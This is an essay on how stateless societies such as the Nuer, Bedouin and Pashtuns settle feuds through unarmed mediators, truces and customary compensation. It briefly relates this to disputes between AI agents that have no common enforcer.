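# Mediators without coercive power: how feuds are settled without a state, and what this shows for AI agents

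## Mediators without force: terms, cases and sources

In many societies without an effective state, a killing brings no police and no trial. The dead man's relatives may take revenge, or they may accept cattle, money or other goods instead. Often a third party, perhaps a priest or a respected elder, tries to persuade them to accept, but has no power to force anyone. Anthropologists have described such mediators in many parts of the world. The best-known examples are the leopard-skin chief of the Nuer in South Sudan, the tribal judges of the Bedouin, and the jirga, an assembly of respected men among the Pashtuns.

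A stateless society, strictly speaking, is one in which nobody has both the right to command everyone else and the means to enforce the command. The phrase most often attached to the idea, "ordered anarchy", comes from the British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard's *The Nuer* (1940). He wrote that the Nuer had no government, and no law either, if law means the judgements of an impartial authority that can also enforce them. Writers also use "stateless" more loosely, for places that lie inside a state on the map but beyond the reach of its police and courts, such as east-central Sinai in the late 1970s. Israel occupied the peninsula, but according to Stewart's *What Is Honor?* (2000), no policeman ever entered the area and no dispute among its Bedouin ever came before an Israeli court.

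### Feud, self-help and compensation

A feud is hostility between two groups over an unsettled killing. It can end in revenge or compensation, and it need not involve much fighting. Among the Nuer, the avengers watched for a chance to spear the killer, but Evans-Pritchard found that they were not very persistent. The Nuer used the word for feud only for deaths within a tribe, where people accepted that cattle were owed for a life. If the killer came from another tribe, nobody expected payment, and any attempt at revenge meant war. So a feud presupposes some tie between the two sides, such as marriages, shared pastures or shared dances, which the killing interrupts and people will eventually want to restore.

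Self-help means enforcing one's own claim, by force or seizure, without a court. A Nuer who had lent an ox and never received the heifer due in return would take a cow from the debtor's herd. Others did not consider this theft, but they argued over whether the debt was real and whether he had taken the right animal. In his own village, the creditor walked into the debtor's kraal, or cattle pen, and a debtor with a weak case let the cow go because he knew the neighbours would side with the creditor. If the debtor lived in another village, the creditor went with a friend or two and waited by the grazing ground. A man's kin would fight for him only if they thought him in the right, but a weak man with a good case was still unlikely to get his cow.

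Compensation is what the offender's side pays the victim's side to end a dispute, including one over a death. The Nuer paid it in cattle, some of which were used to marry a wife in the dead man's name, and her children would count as his.

All three institutions depend on kin groups answering for their members. The Nuer considered it lawful for a murdered person's relatives to kill the murderer or any of his close kin in the male line, but not the sons of his mother's brother, who belonged to a different lineage (a group tracing its descent through men to one ancestor). Otim and Diu (2005), in *Traditional Authority Study Report for Upper Nile Region*, note that a killer's kinsmen also bear responsibility for his act and must contribute to the restitution. Evans-Pritchard saw how strongly the Nuer held to this principle when government troops surrounded a cattle camp and took hostages to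 force the surrender of two prophets. The Nuer complained to him chiefly that the hostages came from the wrong lineages.

Collective liability gives every family a reason to restrain its own young men, though an outsider may find it unjust that men who did nothing can lose their cattle or their lives. In *Dispute Management through Cattle Compensation Among the Nuer in Greater Akobo*, a recent account from eastern South Sudan, Ngeprial argues that young men know their families will bear the consequences of what they do, and that this restrains them where the fear of prison does not. Collective liability also gives a mediator someone to deal with, because a killer on the run has little to offer, while his uncles and cousins have herds and must go on living in the district.

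### From go-between to judge

Third parties differ in how much they decide and in whether anyone can refuse the result.

| Third party | What the third party does | Can a disputant refuse the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Go-between | Carries messages and offers between sides that will not meet | Yes |
| Mediator | Talks to both sides, proposes terms and presses them to agree | Yes |
| Arbitrator | Gives a decision that both sides agreed in advance to accept | Only by breaking their word; there may or may not be anyone to enforce it |
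| Judge in a state court | Gives a decision whether or not the disputants wanted one | No; officials can carry it out by force |

Real cases do not always fit one category. In a quarrel over a stolen cow, a leopard-skin chief and the elders would hear both men, withdraw to confer, and return with a decision that resembled a verdict. Evans-Pritchard's informants made it clear that the chief put it as an opinion, in persuasive language, and that it stood only because both men accepted it, so he was a mediator. The man whom Sinai Bedouin call a judge must find for one side or the other, but the disputants choose him and consent to the hearing, so he is an arbitrator in the sense used here. The jirga is harder to classify. It looks for a decision both sides will accept, but *Crime and War in Afghanistan* (Wardak and Braithwaite 2012) describes how it may also require each side to deposit money,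 guns or land beforehand and lose the deposit if it defies the result. Such a jirga has a little coercive power, which the disputants give it temporarily through their deposits.

Coercive power is the ability to make someone comply by force or by seizing what they own. The disputants in a feud have plenty of it, and the mediator has little or none. Both the dead man's brothers and the killer's brothers own spears (rifles, in later decades). Evans-Pritchard thought this was the main reason anybody paid compensation, writing that "The club and the spear are the sanctions of rights." A chief could settle a feud only when both sides wanted, at least for the time being, to avoid more bloodshed, and they wanted this because each knew the harm the other could do.

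Force still plays a part in these settlements. Each side comes to the talks with a fallback, meaning what it can do and expects to get if the talks fail. For most of the people in this literature, the fallback is violence or the seizure of cattle. If only one side were disarmed, the other would have much less reason to negotiate. The question is what an unarmed mediator can add when the parties are armed.

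The same question arises for AI agents, programs that buy, negotiate or share out resources on someone's behalf, because agents run by different owners may have no common enforcer. If two of them have a dispute, the only third party available may be one that can advise them, or act for them with their permission, but cannot compel either.

### Three peoples

The Nuer are cattle herders who live in the swamps and grasslands on both sides of the Nile in what is now South Sudan. Evans-Pritchard put their number at about 200,000 in the 1930s. They formed a number of tribes with no common organisation, each divided into smaller and smaller sections down to the village. The third party in their feuds is the leopard-skin chief, or *kuaar muon*, a ritual specialist with a sacred tie to the earth, who shelters killers and negotiates compensation. Evans-Pritchard warned that the English title misleads,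 because the man has no authority to command. South Sudan also has chiefs of another kind, whom the colonial government appointed and who sit in courts. According to Leonardi's *Making Order Out of Disorder* (2019), chiefs' courts handle the vast majority of the country's legal cases but have limited means of enforcing their decisions without government support. They also hear homicide cases, although South Sudan's Ministry of Justice and Constitutional Affairs acknowledges in *Customary Court System* that these fall outside their jurisdiction. In Ngeprial's account, the *kuar muon* (the spelling varies) still performs the cleansing after a killing, while chiefs and local authorities help to arrange the handover of cattle.

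The Bedouin are Arabic-speaking tribes, traditionally nomadic herders, and the groups most relevant here live in Sinai, in the Negev desert of southern Israel and in Jordan. Stewart lived among people who kept camels and goats on a plateau with less than 50 millimetres of rain a year, usually in camps of two or three families. Their customary law covered everything up to armed robbery and homicide. Someone with a complaint and the person he accused agreed on a judge, and a guarantor pledged his own honour that they would appear and that the judgement would take effect. Bailey's *Bedouin Law from Sinai and the Negev* (2009) has a chapter on collective responsibility, the Bedouin version of kin liability, and treats it, along with private violence and litigation, as a means of achieving justice.

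States have been more involved with the Bedouin elsewhere than they were on Stewart's plateau. *Palestinian Informal Justice*, an entry in Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, records that British administrators set up tribal courts around Beersheba and named judges from each of the major tribes. After 1948 Jordan encouraged people in the West Bank to settle cases outside state courts. The Negev Bedouin now live under both tribal custom and Israeli law. *The Tribal Challenge*, whose author went to the Negev in the late 1990s to work for the district attorney, acknowledges that the state's law is sometimes unenforceable.

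The Pashtuns live on both sides of the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Their jirga (the word means "circle") can be a meeting of one small lineage or of several tribes, and the men sit in a ring so that nobody sits at the head. Older men known for wisdom and honesty do most of the mediating. When a village jirga fails, the parties can ask for a larger one with elders from a balance of tribes. Families answer for their members here as well. After a grave offence, the offender's relatives go to the victim's house to ask for pardon, a form of *nanawate*, the custom of going to an opponent or a powerful person to ask for protection or reconciliation. At its worst, family responsibility has meant handing over a girl from the killer's side in marriage to a relative of the dead man. Afghan governments have alternately opposed the jirga and sought its support. The Communists tried to crush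 it as a rival to central power, and President Karzai defended it against foreign and Afghan advocates of state courts. Wardak and Braithwaite cite estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of Afghan disputes, civil and criminal, were still going to jirgas or to their non-Pashtun equivalent, the *shura*.

### How far to trust the accounts

Evans-Pritchard's book has had more influence on this subject than any other, but he did the fieldwork for it under poor conditions. The government of the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan, which had recently defeated the Nuer militarily, asked for the study and paid for most of it. He spent about a year in the country, which he did not think was adequate: three and a half months in 1930, five and a half in 1931, and seven weeks each in 1935 and 1936. He had no interpreter and at first no usable command of the language, and in many camps people understandably treated him as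 an enemy.

He also wrote that nearly everything in the book rested on direct observation, but he makes clear that his account of the leopard-skin chief is an exception. He attended one discussion between a chief and the kin of a dead man, in circumstances he calls unusual. He never saw a chief utter a curse or settle a lesser dispute, and he believed that chiefs settled such disputes very rarely. Nuer could tell him the compensation due for a broken leg or a lost eye, but he recorded nobody who had received it except through a government court. His account is therefore a careful summary of what Nuer told him, which is good evidence of how they understood the institution but much weaker evidence of how often it worked.

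The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo later raised a broader objection, reading *The Nuer* as a product of colonial domination that portrayed the Nuer in terms of the Western institutions they lacked. Free (1991), in *The Politics and Philosophical Genealogy of Evans-Pritchard's The Nuer*, replies that Evans-Pritchard was no apologist for empire, and that sentences such as "the Nuer have no law" were aimed at the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who had expected societies of this type to have harsh, punitive law. That seems a fair defence of Evans-Pritchard. It is also a reason to treat the sentence with care, since a remark aimed at a theory is a poor description of daily life.

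A more important disagreement is a factual one, about how seriously people took the chief's curse. Evans-Pritchard took it to be a conventional threat that everyone expected and allowed for. Pendle (2023), in *Spiritual Contestations*, working largely from oral histories among the western Nuer and their Dinka neighbours, found that people remembered these priests as able to curse a man to death and go unpunished. In one story a man under the protection of a gun-owner slept with a priest's wife, decided that no gun could save him, and lay down before the priest to be killed. The two writers drew on different places and periods (Evans-Pritchard spent most of his time among the eastern Nuer), so both may be right. But if Pendle's version held widely, "without force" needs a qualification, because a man who believes a curse can kill him is under threat, whether or not an outsider shares that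 belief. The chief still had no ordinary means of compelling people. Evans-Pritchard says that he had neither powerful kinsmen nor a large community behind him.

Nuer settlement had changed by the time anthropologists studied it again. Howell's *Manual of Nuer Law* (1954) shows how the colonial chiefs' courts built a system on Nuer custom that included many concepts previously unknown to the Nuer. An account of "traditional" Nuer settlement from after the 1930s may well partly describe the courts' version.

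The Bedouin evidence is the best of the three. Stewart worked among one tribe between 1976 and 1982, while its law was in daily use and no state court competed with it, and he recorded people talking. In a review of *Texts in Sinai Bedouin Law*, Stewart's published selection, Palva counts 69 texts, all but five of them speech recorded in authentic situations, and estimates that they make up less than two per cent of what Stewart collected. Marx did eighteen months of fieldwork in the Negev between 1960 and 1963, and Bailey's book draws on forty years of fieldwork in Sinai and the Negev. The evidence is limited in range, because what held on an empty plateau that no government cared about may not hold for Bedouin who live beside a town.

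Accounts of the jirga often describe how one ought to go. Wardak and Braithwaite write that refusing a *nanawate* breaks the tribal code, "so pardon and reconciliation generally follow", which infers what people do from what the rule requires. They acknowledge problems, including the exclusion of women and warlords who bent jirgas to their own ends. They also advocate for jirgas, arguing that the Afghan state and its NATO backers should have supported them much earlier. Leaders of the Afghan judiciary once threatened to prosecute one of the pair for publishing evidence that the courts were more corrupt than jirgas. The opinion surveys they rely on asked Afghans which institution they trusted and used, but did not record the outcomes of jirgas. The last survey was in 2011, ten years before the Taliban returned to power.

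## Who is accepted as mediator, and how the killing is paused

Before the two sides can discuss compensation in cattle for a death, the dead man's relatives have to stop hunting the killer, and both sides have to let a third person conduct the talks. Among the Nuer, the leopard-skin chief dealt with both problems, usually starting as soon as the killer came to his home.

### Asylum among the Nuer

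A Nuer who had killed a man hurried to the home of a leopard-skin chief. He could not eat or drink until the chief had cut his arm, because Nuer believed that the dead man's blood had somehow passed into him and had to come out. The chief made one or two vertical cuts, drawing a fishing spear down from the shoulder, and sacrificed a steer, ram or he-goat that the killer gave him. The ban on eating and drinking must have kept most killers from delaying the visit, so the chief would learn of the death early and know where the killer was.

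The killer then lived with the chief as his guest until the settlement. Nobody could shed blood there, because the chief was sacred. The avengers came by from time to time to see whether the killer had left the homestead. Evans-Pritchard thought the practice was general, though he allowed that men perhaps ran to a chief only when they badly feared revenge.

He attributes the avengers' restraint to the chief's sacredness, but his account of duty suggests a further reason. Vengeance was the strongest obligation a man owed his father's kin, and relatives who made no effort to avenge a death would have felt great shame. Men who lay in wait outside a homestead they could not enter were making an effort, so they could go home without disgrace even without having killed anyone.

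The asylum protected only the killer. The avengers could also lawfully kill his brothers and his father's brothers' sons, who by Evans-Pritchard's account could not go about without fear of ambush until they had handed over some twenty cattle. So even while the killer was safe with the chief, the relatives who would have to help pay the compensation had a strong reason to want the talks to begin.

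In the meantime, a rule about food kept the two families apart without anyone having to stand between them. The killer's close kin and the dead man's close kin could not eat or drink together, or use dishes the other side had used, even in a third person's house. Nuer believed that anyone who did so would die. Since a man ate in all the homesteads of his village, his neighbours soon came under the ban as well, which made an unsettled killing a nuisance to many people who had no part in it. When people from several villages met at a dance, the men of each village arrived in war formation and stayed in it throughout, ready to help if one of them was attacked.

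The chief waited some weeks, because the dead man's people were unlikely to listen until they had held the mortuary ceremony and their tempers had cooled a little. He went first to the killer's family, to find out what cattle they had and whether they would pay, so that he had something to offer when he visited the bereaved.

Neighbours settled faster. The killer's side often handed over one cow at once, as a sign of good faith, so that people could go on living together. Peacemaking could begin before anybody had died. When a man speared someone from a nearby village, his people would send the spear and a sheep for sacrifice to the wounded man's people, who could treat the spear with magic to keep the wound from killing him. If he died anyway, his kin were likely to accept cattle without much reluctance.

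Chiefs sometimes prevented a battle by running between the two lines and hoeing up the ground, which gave the older men a chance to hold back the young ones. Evans-Pritchard thought this worked only between close neighbours who did not want to kill each other. He once saw elders from both sides prevent a fight between villages, but it was clear to him that they would have achieved little if the young men had been eager to fight.

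### The standing of the leopard-skin chief

The chief's tie to the earth let him bless and curse, though the curse played a part mainly when the dead man's family was about to give way. His place in society mattered too. In each tribe one dominant clan counted as the owners of the land, and Evans-Pritchard calls its members aristocrats, though they ruled nobody. In most of the country he knew, the chiefs came from other clans and lived there as strangers. Nuer spoke of a quarrel between two sections of a tribe as one between branches of the dominant clan, so a chief from outside that clan belonged to neither branch.

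Nuer seem to have applied the same thinking to the chiefs themselves. If someone killed a leopard-skin chief, an aristocrat performed the compensation ceremonies instead of another chief. According to Evans-Pritchard, this was because Nuer regarded all wearers of the leopard skin as a kind of kin, who could not marry into one another's families. A second chief would therefore have been a relative of the victim.

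The chief often ended up with nothing for his work. He received two beasts and meat from the sacrifices, but had to give one of the beasts to a kinsman who assisted him. The killer expected him to contribute a cow towards the compensation, and had been eating his food for weeks or longer. This must have made it hard to accuse the chief of taking up feuds for profit. It also means that a man without cattle could hardly have done the job.

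That last point bears on an old dispute about how weak the chief was. Peter Greuel's *The Leopard-Skin Chief*, published in *American Anthropologist* in 1971, argued against Evans-Pritchard that the chief had real political power, which rested on his wealth and the support he could gather. If Greuel was right, the most famous mediator without force in anthropology was closer to a local strongman. The journal printed a reply, *A Note on the Leopard-Skin Chief*, the following year.

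Some of the evidence in *The Nuer* fits Greuel's view. The chief needed the means to house and feed a fugitive. In parts of three tribal areas, people told Evans-Pritchard that some chiefs were aristocrats after all. And because no feud could end without a chief, he could warn a stubborn family that if they would not listen to him now, he would not listen to them when they were in the same trouble.

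More of the evidence suggests that the office itself gave a leopard-skin chief little influence outside his ritual duties. Evans-Pritchard never saw Nuer treat a chief with more respect than anyone else, and he could not pick out the chiefs in a camp from how people treated them. Local influence belonged to men the Nuer called bulls, heads of large families who owned enough cows to entertain guests and attract young kinsmen to live with them. According to Evans-Pritchard, most of the chiefs appointed by the colonial government were bulls, and a leopard-skin chief had wider influence only if he was also a bull.

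Evans-Pritchard arrived in 1930, a year after Otim and Diu say Nuer resistance to the British ended. He wrote that "to-day" chiefs had no authority through their power to curse, so they may once have had more. But the first British officers to enter the country, around 1902, reported finding hardly anyone with enough authority to build an administration on. Most likely, some chiefs were rich and influential but many were not. If so, Greuel's argument describes some chiefs correctly but does not show that a chief needed a following to settle a feud.

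### How Pashtuns choose a jirga

Most Nuer chiefs were outsiders to the quarrel, but Pashtun villagers usually want their mediators to be men who already know it. The best account of how they choose these men is Smith's *Community-Based Dispute Resolution Processes in Nangarhar Province* (2009), written for the Afghanistan Research and Evaluation Unit, an independent research organisation in Kabul. Between January 2007 and January 2008, her team worked in two villages in eastern Afghanistan, one of the Shinwaar tribe and one of the Muhmand, and interviewed villagers, elders and district officials.

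The members of a jirga there changed from one dispute to the next, and anywhere from four men to several hundred might attend. A disputant could in theory ask anyone to represent him, but in practice people turned to the older men, whom they expected to care about the whole community. The men also needed to know how disputes were customarily settled and who in the village had done what to whom.

Knowledge of the village mattered most in disputes over land. Many families had fled to Pakistan during the wars and returned to find others on their fields. Title deeds were often missing, forged, or issued by a government that had since fallen, so the old men's memory was the best record left. An official responsible for civil cases told Smith's team about an irrigation dispute in which neither side could produce a deed. He said he could not tell who was right, but the elders could because they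 lived there. Some villagers distrusted the council of elders at the district centre because its members came from many villages and would not know the background.

Most of these men, perhaps all, had fathers or grandfathers who did the same work. One woman explained that her brothers and cousins had learned it by serving tea and food at the meetings in her father's house. But the villagers insisted that nobody inherits the role automatically, and that people would pass over a dishonest son. Two of the most respected members had started young. One, now in his early thirties, lost his father as a boy while the family was involved in two disputes. He attended so many jirgas on the family's behalf that other people began asking him to sit on theirs. The other volunteered in his twenties, during the Soviet war, because he was embarrassed that nobody else from his kin group had come forward to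 represent it.

Women almost never sat on the jirga, but older women, known as white-hairs, settled quarrels inside households and between women. In one case involving a violent husband, they advised the jirga and helped persuade the two families to accept its terms.

Smith separates authority, which rests on respect, from coercive power. Villagers gave elders the right to decide because they respected them. They generally did not think a man who got his way by force had that right, though some men had both respect and force. Villagers complained most when someone else chose who would decide. Several people in the Muhmand village said that when a case reached the district governor, he sent it back with his own agents at the top of the list of members, and that the agents then took money from both sides and shared it with him.

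### Giving the elders authority

Even respected elders need *waak*, or authority, to decide a case, and the parties grant it at the start of every dispute. The villagers knew several kinds of *waak* and commonly used two.

With a full grant, the elders may settle the matter in whatever way they think will bring peace, and the parties cannot appeal the decision. With a limited grant, the elders must follow the tribe's earlier decisions, including its fixed prices for particular injuries. A party who thinks the elders have departed from custom can go to a second group of elders. If the first group cannot convince the second, the decision is void.

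Villagers used the limited grant much less, although in theory it protects the parties better, and some said that elders would not accept a case on those terms. One elder explained that when it is one man's word against another's, custom requires somebody to swear an oath, usually on the Quran. Everyone then believes that somebody has lied under oath, and that starts a new quarrel. With a full grant, the elders can avoid the oath and look for a settlement both families can accept.

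Smith reproduces a 1985 letter in which two men gave elders authority over a land dispute. The men promised to accept whatever the elders decided, or else pay 10,000 Afghanis and count as disobedient people of the village. A letter like this makes the jirga an arbitrator, but only for the people and the case it covers.

Elders were not supposed to profit. They paid for their food and travel out of the money the parties had deposited, and returned the rest. One woman who had deposited 20,000 rupees got 14,000 back, and the elders told her that the difference had been spent on a sheep to eat and on the man at the district office who recorded the decision. If someone rejected the outcome, the elders usually divided that person's deposit among themselves, although some refused their share because they thought Islam forbade it. One disputant suspected that they would deliberately reach a decision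 he could not accept so that they could keep his money. Smith thinks the elders had little opportunity to do this, since few people refused, but the incentive was still a bad one. A leopard-skin chief had no comparable incentive, because he earned his two beasts by helping to end a feud.

### Bedouin judges

Bedouin also choose their judge case by case, but their judges are more specialised. *Ḥaqq Akhu Manshad* (Kressel 1993) describes how the ʿAzazme, a tribe whose land stretches south from Beersheba, take major and minor wrongs to different judges. The *manshad* hears the gravest offences against honour, and the *qassas* examines wounds and sets a price on them. Bedouin law is unwritten and varies considerably by region, so a litigant has to find a man who knows the relevant part of it.

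Some Bedouin third parties are not legal experts. A review of Bailey's book, published by SPME (Scholars for Peace in the Middle East, an academic advocacy group), lists sheikhs, judges, elders, warriors and men of power among those who take part in negotiation. *The Quest for Order Among Awlad Ali of the Western Desert* (Mohsen 1970) describes a people in Egypt among whom Mohsen lived in 1965 and 1966. They had formal tribal rules but no central authority, and local political leaders did the most to uphold the rules. Such leaders have supporters, as Greuel thought the leopard-skin chief did, so a disputant who ignores one risks offending a whole group. This puts pressure on disputants even if the leader cannot give them orders.

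In several countries the state now also backs mediators. A 1980 Egyptian law gave committees of experienced tribal judges a place in the legal system of northern Sinai. According to Emad's *Tribal customary law in contemporary Jordan*, Jordanian sheikhs work in a lasting partnership with regional governors and the police, and the government supports tribal practice because it brings stability. Jordanian sheikhs today are therefore poor evidence of what mediators can do without force.

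Where the state is weak but present, the parties may not agree on whom to go to. Welchman's *The Bedouin Judge, the Mufti, and the Chief Islamic Justice* examines a killing in Gaza in 2005, at a time of failing central authority and bitter political rivalry. The people involved turned to tribal law, Islamic law and the statutes of the Palestinian Authority. A family with that much choice can hold out for the forum that seems likely to favour it, which an ordinary Nuer family could not do because only a leopard-skin chief could close a feud.

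### Truces and those who break them

The Nuer protected a killer by putting him in a place where nobody could attack him. Pashtuns and Bedouin rely more on a truce, an agreed period without attacks. The Nuer arrangement does not require the avengers' consent, so it works in the first hours, when they would refuse. A truce takes longer to arrange, but it can cover the whole family.

The Pashtun truce is called *teega*, or stone. The elders tell both sides to do nothing about the dispute for a fixed time and to behave as if they had no quarrel. Among the Shinwaar, this could last as long as six years. An older Shinwaar woman told Smith's team that a family which has just lost someone is so angry that it will kill unless there is a truce. By the time the truce ends, the anger has faded a little and the elders have had time to look for a solution. According to a senior elder, the Shinwaar also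 put all their old hostilities under truce during the war years, when everybody had weapons.

Six years is much longer than the few weeks that the Nuer chief waited, but Pashtun revenge has no time limit. A prosecutor told the team that if the state imprisons a Shinwaar murderer, the victim's family will wait until he comes out and then kill him. Prison can delay revenge for years without ending the feud, because nobody is using the time to bring the families together. A truce would presumably do no better if the elders did nothing during it.

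People told Smith that a man who broke a truce would be ostracized by his kin group, and that elders also used deposits and fines to make truces hold. In one case the Muhmand were building a mosque on land that the Shinwaar also claimed. The jirga declared a truce and warned the Muhmand that they would owe a million Afghanis if they kept building before the dispute was over. The truce gave the two sides more time but did not settle the dispute, which eventually went up to the provincial council.

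In 2002 Shinwaar elders and a district governor signed a list of twenty rules for dealing with offences, also called *teega*. The last rule called on the government to imprison anyone who refused for four months to sit down and settle. None of the elders Smith's team interviewed mentioned the agreement, though the team did not ask them about it directly. The team also found no case that followed it exactly.

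Bedouin call their truce *ʿatwa*. Respected men go to the dead man's family and ask for it on the killer's behalf, and the family grants it for a limited time, which it may extend. The killer's close relatives often have to leave the district and live under the protection of another group. A guarantor, usually a man of some standing, pledges his honour that the truce will hold. If an avenger kills during the truce, he wrongs the guarantor as well as his victim's kin, and the guarantor has his own claim to satisfaction.

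### Outsiders, relatives, experts and holy men

The Nuer could use an outsider as mediator because they rarely needed anyone to establish the facts. A Nuer rarely denied the harm he had done. He said that the other man had wronged him first, and Evans-Pritchard's informants would have found it strange for a chief to pass judgment on a homicide. A stranger who knew nothing about the quarrel's history was therefore at little disadvantage. A Pashtun jirga dealing with a disputed field has to establish who farmed it thirty years ago, and only neighbours know that. But neighbours also have cousins, debts and grudges in the village, which may bias them. Game theorists have studied whether a biased mediator is sometimes easier to believe. Smith's team found only one case in which the parties brought in elders from other villages, a large land dispute between two Muhmand kin groups.

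People related to both sides have more influence than any stranger. In a Nuer feud, honour required the dead man's close kin to refuse the cattle offered as compensation. His distant paternal kin and his relatives through women would receive none of the cattle, and their honour was not at stake. They also had a right to speak, and they joined the chief in arguing for acceptance. But people in this position are plentiful only where the two groups have intermarried for a long time, and Nuer said that a feud was unlikely to develop there anyway. Distant sections of a tribe had few such go-betweens, although they needed them most.

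An expert's knowledge lets the parties predict roughly what he will decide. If they have given him only limited authority, it also lets them have another expert check his decision. But this knowledge tends to stay in a few families, as the tea-serving sons in Nangarhar show, which gives people a reason to bribe the few men who decide everyone's disputes.

Only a sacred person could protect a hunted man without the hunters' agreement, as the leopard-skin chief did on the first day. Pashtuns have religious specialists too, but in the two villages that Smith's team studied, the mullah normally prayed at the beginning and end of the jirga and kept out of the decision. Villagers associated religious law and the state courts with naming a winner and a loser, but they wanted a jirga to bring peace. Sacred standing also works only among people who believe in it, and a leopard-skin chief's ritual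 work seldom extended beyond one section of a tribe.

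## Agreeing on compensation

Once asylum or a truce has stopped the killing, the two families still have to agree on a payment. Most peoples who settle deaths this way have a customary price that everybody knows, so much of the bargaining is about whether the victim's family will accept it and how much the killer's side must hand over at once.

### Cattle for a Nuer life

In the 1930s the payment for a Nuer life was, in theory, forty to fifty cattle. Evans-Pritchard thought the killer's kin seldom refused outright when the leopard-skin chief asked them to pay, unless they lived very far from the avengers or the two sections already had several unsettled feuds. But he suspected that some who agreed did not mean to pay in full.

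The dead man's family did not expect all the cattle at once. After about twenty had changed hands, the two sides held the rites of atonement and the danger of ambush eased. The rest was a debt that might last for years. In effect, a partial payment was enough to end the immediate danger, though it took the full payment to honour the dead man.

Evans-Pritchard gives the figure of twenty cattle twice more. A man who killed a close relative, such as his father's brother's son, owed only about twenty. His father's brothers and their sons would normally have helped him pay, but now they were the ones being paid. He still had to pay some cattle to compensate the dead man's household, provide animals for the sacrifices, and obtain a wife for the dead man's ghost. When each side had lost a man, each paid the other, perhaps twenty cattle. Twenty may have been roughly what a family needed to do its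 duty by a dead man, though Evans-Pritchard does not draw this connection.

The largest part of that duty was probably the marriage in his name, for which the bride's family received cattle. In Ngeprial's account, one of the dead man's brothers or another close relative fathers the children. The need for cattle helps explain why the Nuer have been slow to accept money. In Greater Akobo today, families who pay partly in cash must still pay at least 70 per cent in cattle.

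When both sides in a Nuer feud had lost a man, they still exchanged cattle, although the payments cancelled out and left both herds about the same size. People considered the exchange necessary because both ghosts had to be appeased and the living on both sides had to keep their honour. If each family had kept its own cattle, nothing would have shown that the other side had paid for the man it had killed. Pashtuns come closer to skipping the payments. *An Economic Interpretation of the Pashtunwali* (Ginsburg 2011), a study of the Pashtun code of honour by an American law professor, explains that a revenge killing offsets the original one and that the avengers owe compensation for any further deaths, which gives them a reason to stop at one.

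### Mentawai, Bedouin and Pashtun payments

The Mentawai people of Siberut, an island off the west coast of Sumatra, grow sago and raise pigs. They settle most wrongs with a payment from the offender to the victim, called *tulou*, in goods such as pigs, sago trees and cooking pots. They think of it as a replacement for what the victim lost plus a penalty of equal value, so a man who steals a pig should pay the value of two pigs. The payment should be larger if the offender hid the theft or had stolen before, and smaller if the culprit was a child or an animal, as when one man's pig eats another man's chicken.

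The penalty may serve at least two purposes. Pashtuns also make a thief return the goods and pay something extra. Ginsburg points out that because some thieves are never found, theft would be profitable on average if those who were caught only had to return the goods. Fitouchi and Singh (2023), in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, focus on the victim. A man who gets only his pig back has no assurance that the thief, or somebody who was watching, will not take the next one.

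The rule of doubling leaves plenty to argue about. In one Mentawai village, a man's deer trap killed a neighbour's cow, the only one in the area and worth about ten large female pigs. The owner demanded two cows, a chainsaw, several pigs, large cooking woks and more. Two local officials mediated, with about thirty people watching. The officials could make suggestions but had no evident power to enforce them. They proposed starting with the cheapest items, and within an hour the trapper's clan had agreed to give three pigs, two woks, a taro field and some trees and gardens.

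Then an elder of the trapper's clan objected that the demand was obscene, since the owner had already split the meat with the clan. Both sides began shouting about old accusations of sorcery, and the onlookers calmed them down. The officials suggested dropping the chainsaw and one of the cows. The owner's eldest son accepted, saying that he and his brothers had long lives ahead of them and wanted good relations. After two and a half hours, the trapper's clan owed one cow, which they would buy when they had saved enough.

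Bedouin blood money is a payment for a life, traditionally made in camels. In Sinai, early in the twentieth century, it was forty-one camels. In Egypt's Western Desert it was £300, or in some cases £400. Bedouin thought a man of seventy was worth less to his tribe than a man of twenty-five, but the law used one average price for both. The law sorted camels into classes so that a payer could not meet his debt with his worst animals. "Three camels" ordinarily meant one each from the second, third and fourth classes, and only blood money and other serious cases required a camel of the first class. Injuries had a separate code, which the expert in wounds applied.

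Pashtuns use the word *por* for the debt that a wrongdoer owes, and *nerkh* for the recognised penalty for a particular wrong. Some penalties are measured in killings, so that kidnapping a married woman carries the same penalty as seven murders. Payment may be in money and may also include girls given in marriage. In a case from Pakistan that Ginsburg cites, two men of the Waziri tribe quarrelled over water, and the son of one shot and killed the son of the other. The elders awarded the dead man's family 300,000 Pakistani rupees and marriages between the families. The dead man's father accepted the marriages but turned down the money.

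Sometimes a killer owes no compensation. In one case, a poppy farmer could not repay a loan, and the lender said he would take the farmer's wife and children instead. The farmer shot him dead. The jirga decided that the farmer owed the lender's family nothing, apparently because the demand had itself been an offence against honour. A list of customary payments can set the amount owed for a killing, but the parties still have to agree that the killing was a wrong.

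### When a deal is possible

Suppose a man has killed somebody from a neighbouring village, and his kin expect a feud to hurt them as much as losing 60 cattle would, because one of them might be speared and they would have to stay away from some pastures. They should be willing to pay up to 60 cattle to avoid the feud.

The dead man's kin value revenge as highly as 50 cattle. But they might die in the attempt, and they would lose the help of relatives who had married into the other village. They consider these drawbacks as bad as losing 20 cattle. On balance, revenge is worth 30 cattle to them, so they do better by accepting any larger payment. Any payment between 30 and 60 cattle leaves both families better off than a feud.

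These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. Let *L* be what the killer's side expects to lose in a feud, *R* what revenge is worth to the victim's side, and *C* what taking revenge would cost them. The killer's side will pay at most *L*, and the victim's side will accept no less than *R* − *C*. A deal is possible if *L* is greater than *R* − *C*, and the range of possible prices is *L* + *C* − *R* wide. A more dangerous feud raises *L*, *C* or both, which usually widens the range. But if the victim's side takes satisfaction in every loss its enemy suffers, a rise in *L* also raises *R*, and the range may not widen.

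The result depends on the distance between the two families. If they belong to remote sections of a tribe, they seldom meet, so the killer's kin have less to fear and the avengers have less to lose.

| In cattle (illustrative) | Neighbouring villages | Distant sections |
|---|---|---|
| Killer's side: expected loss in a feud, and so the most they will pay (*L*) | 60 | 25 |
| Victim's side: worth of revenge (*R*) | 50 | 40 |
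| Victim's side: cost of taking revenge (*C*) | 20 | 5 |
| Least the victim's side will accept (*R* − *C*) | 30 | 35 |
| Possible prices | 30 to 60 | None |

Evans-Pritchard reported much the same pattern. Nuer settled killings between neighbours quickly and often left those between distant sections unsettled. Howell, whom Fitouchi and Singh quote, noticed that the more remote the relationship, the larger the payment needed and the less likely it was to be paid. The model explains both, because distance raises the least that the victim's side will accept and lowers the most that the killer's side will pay.

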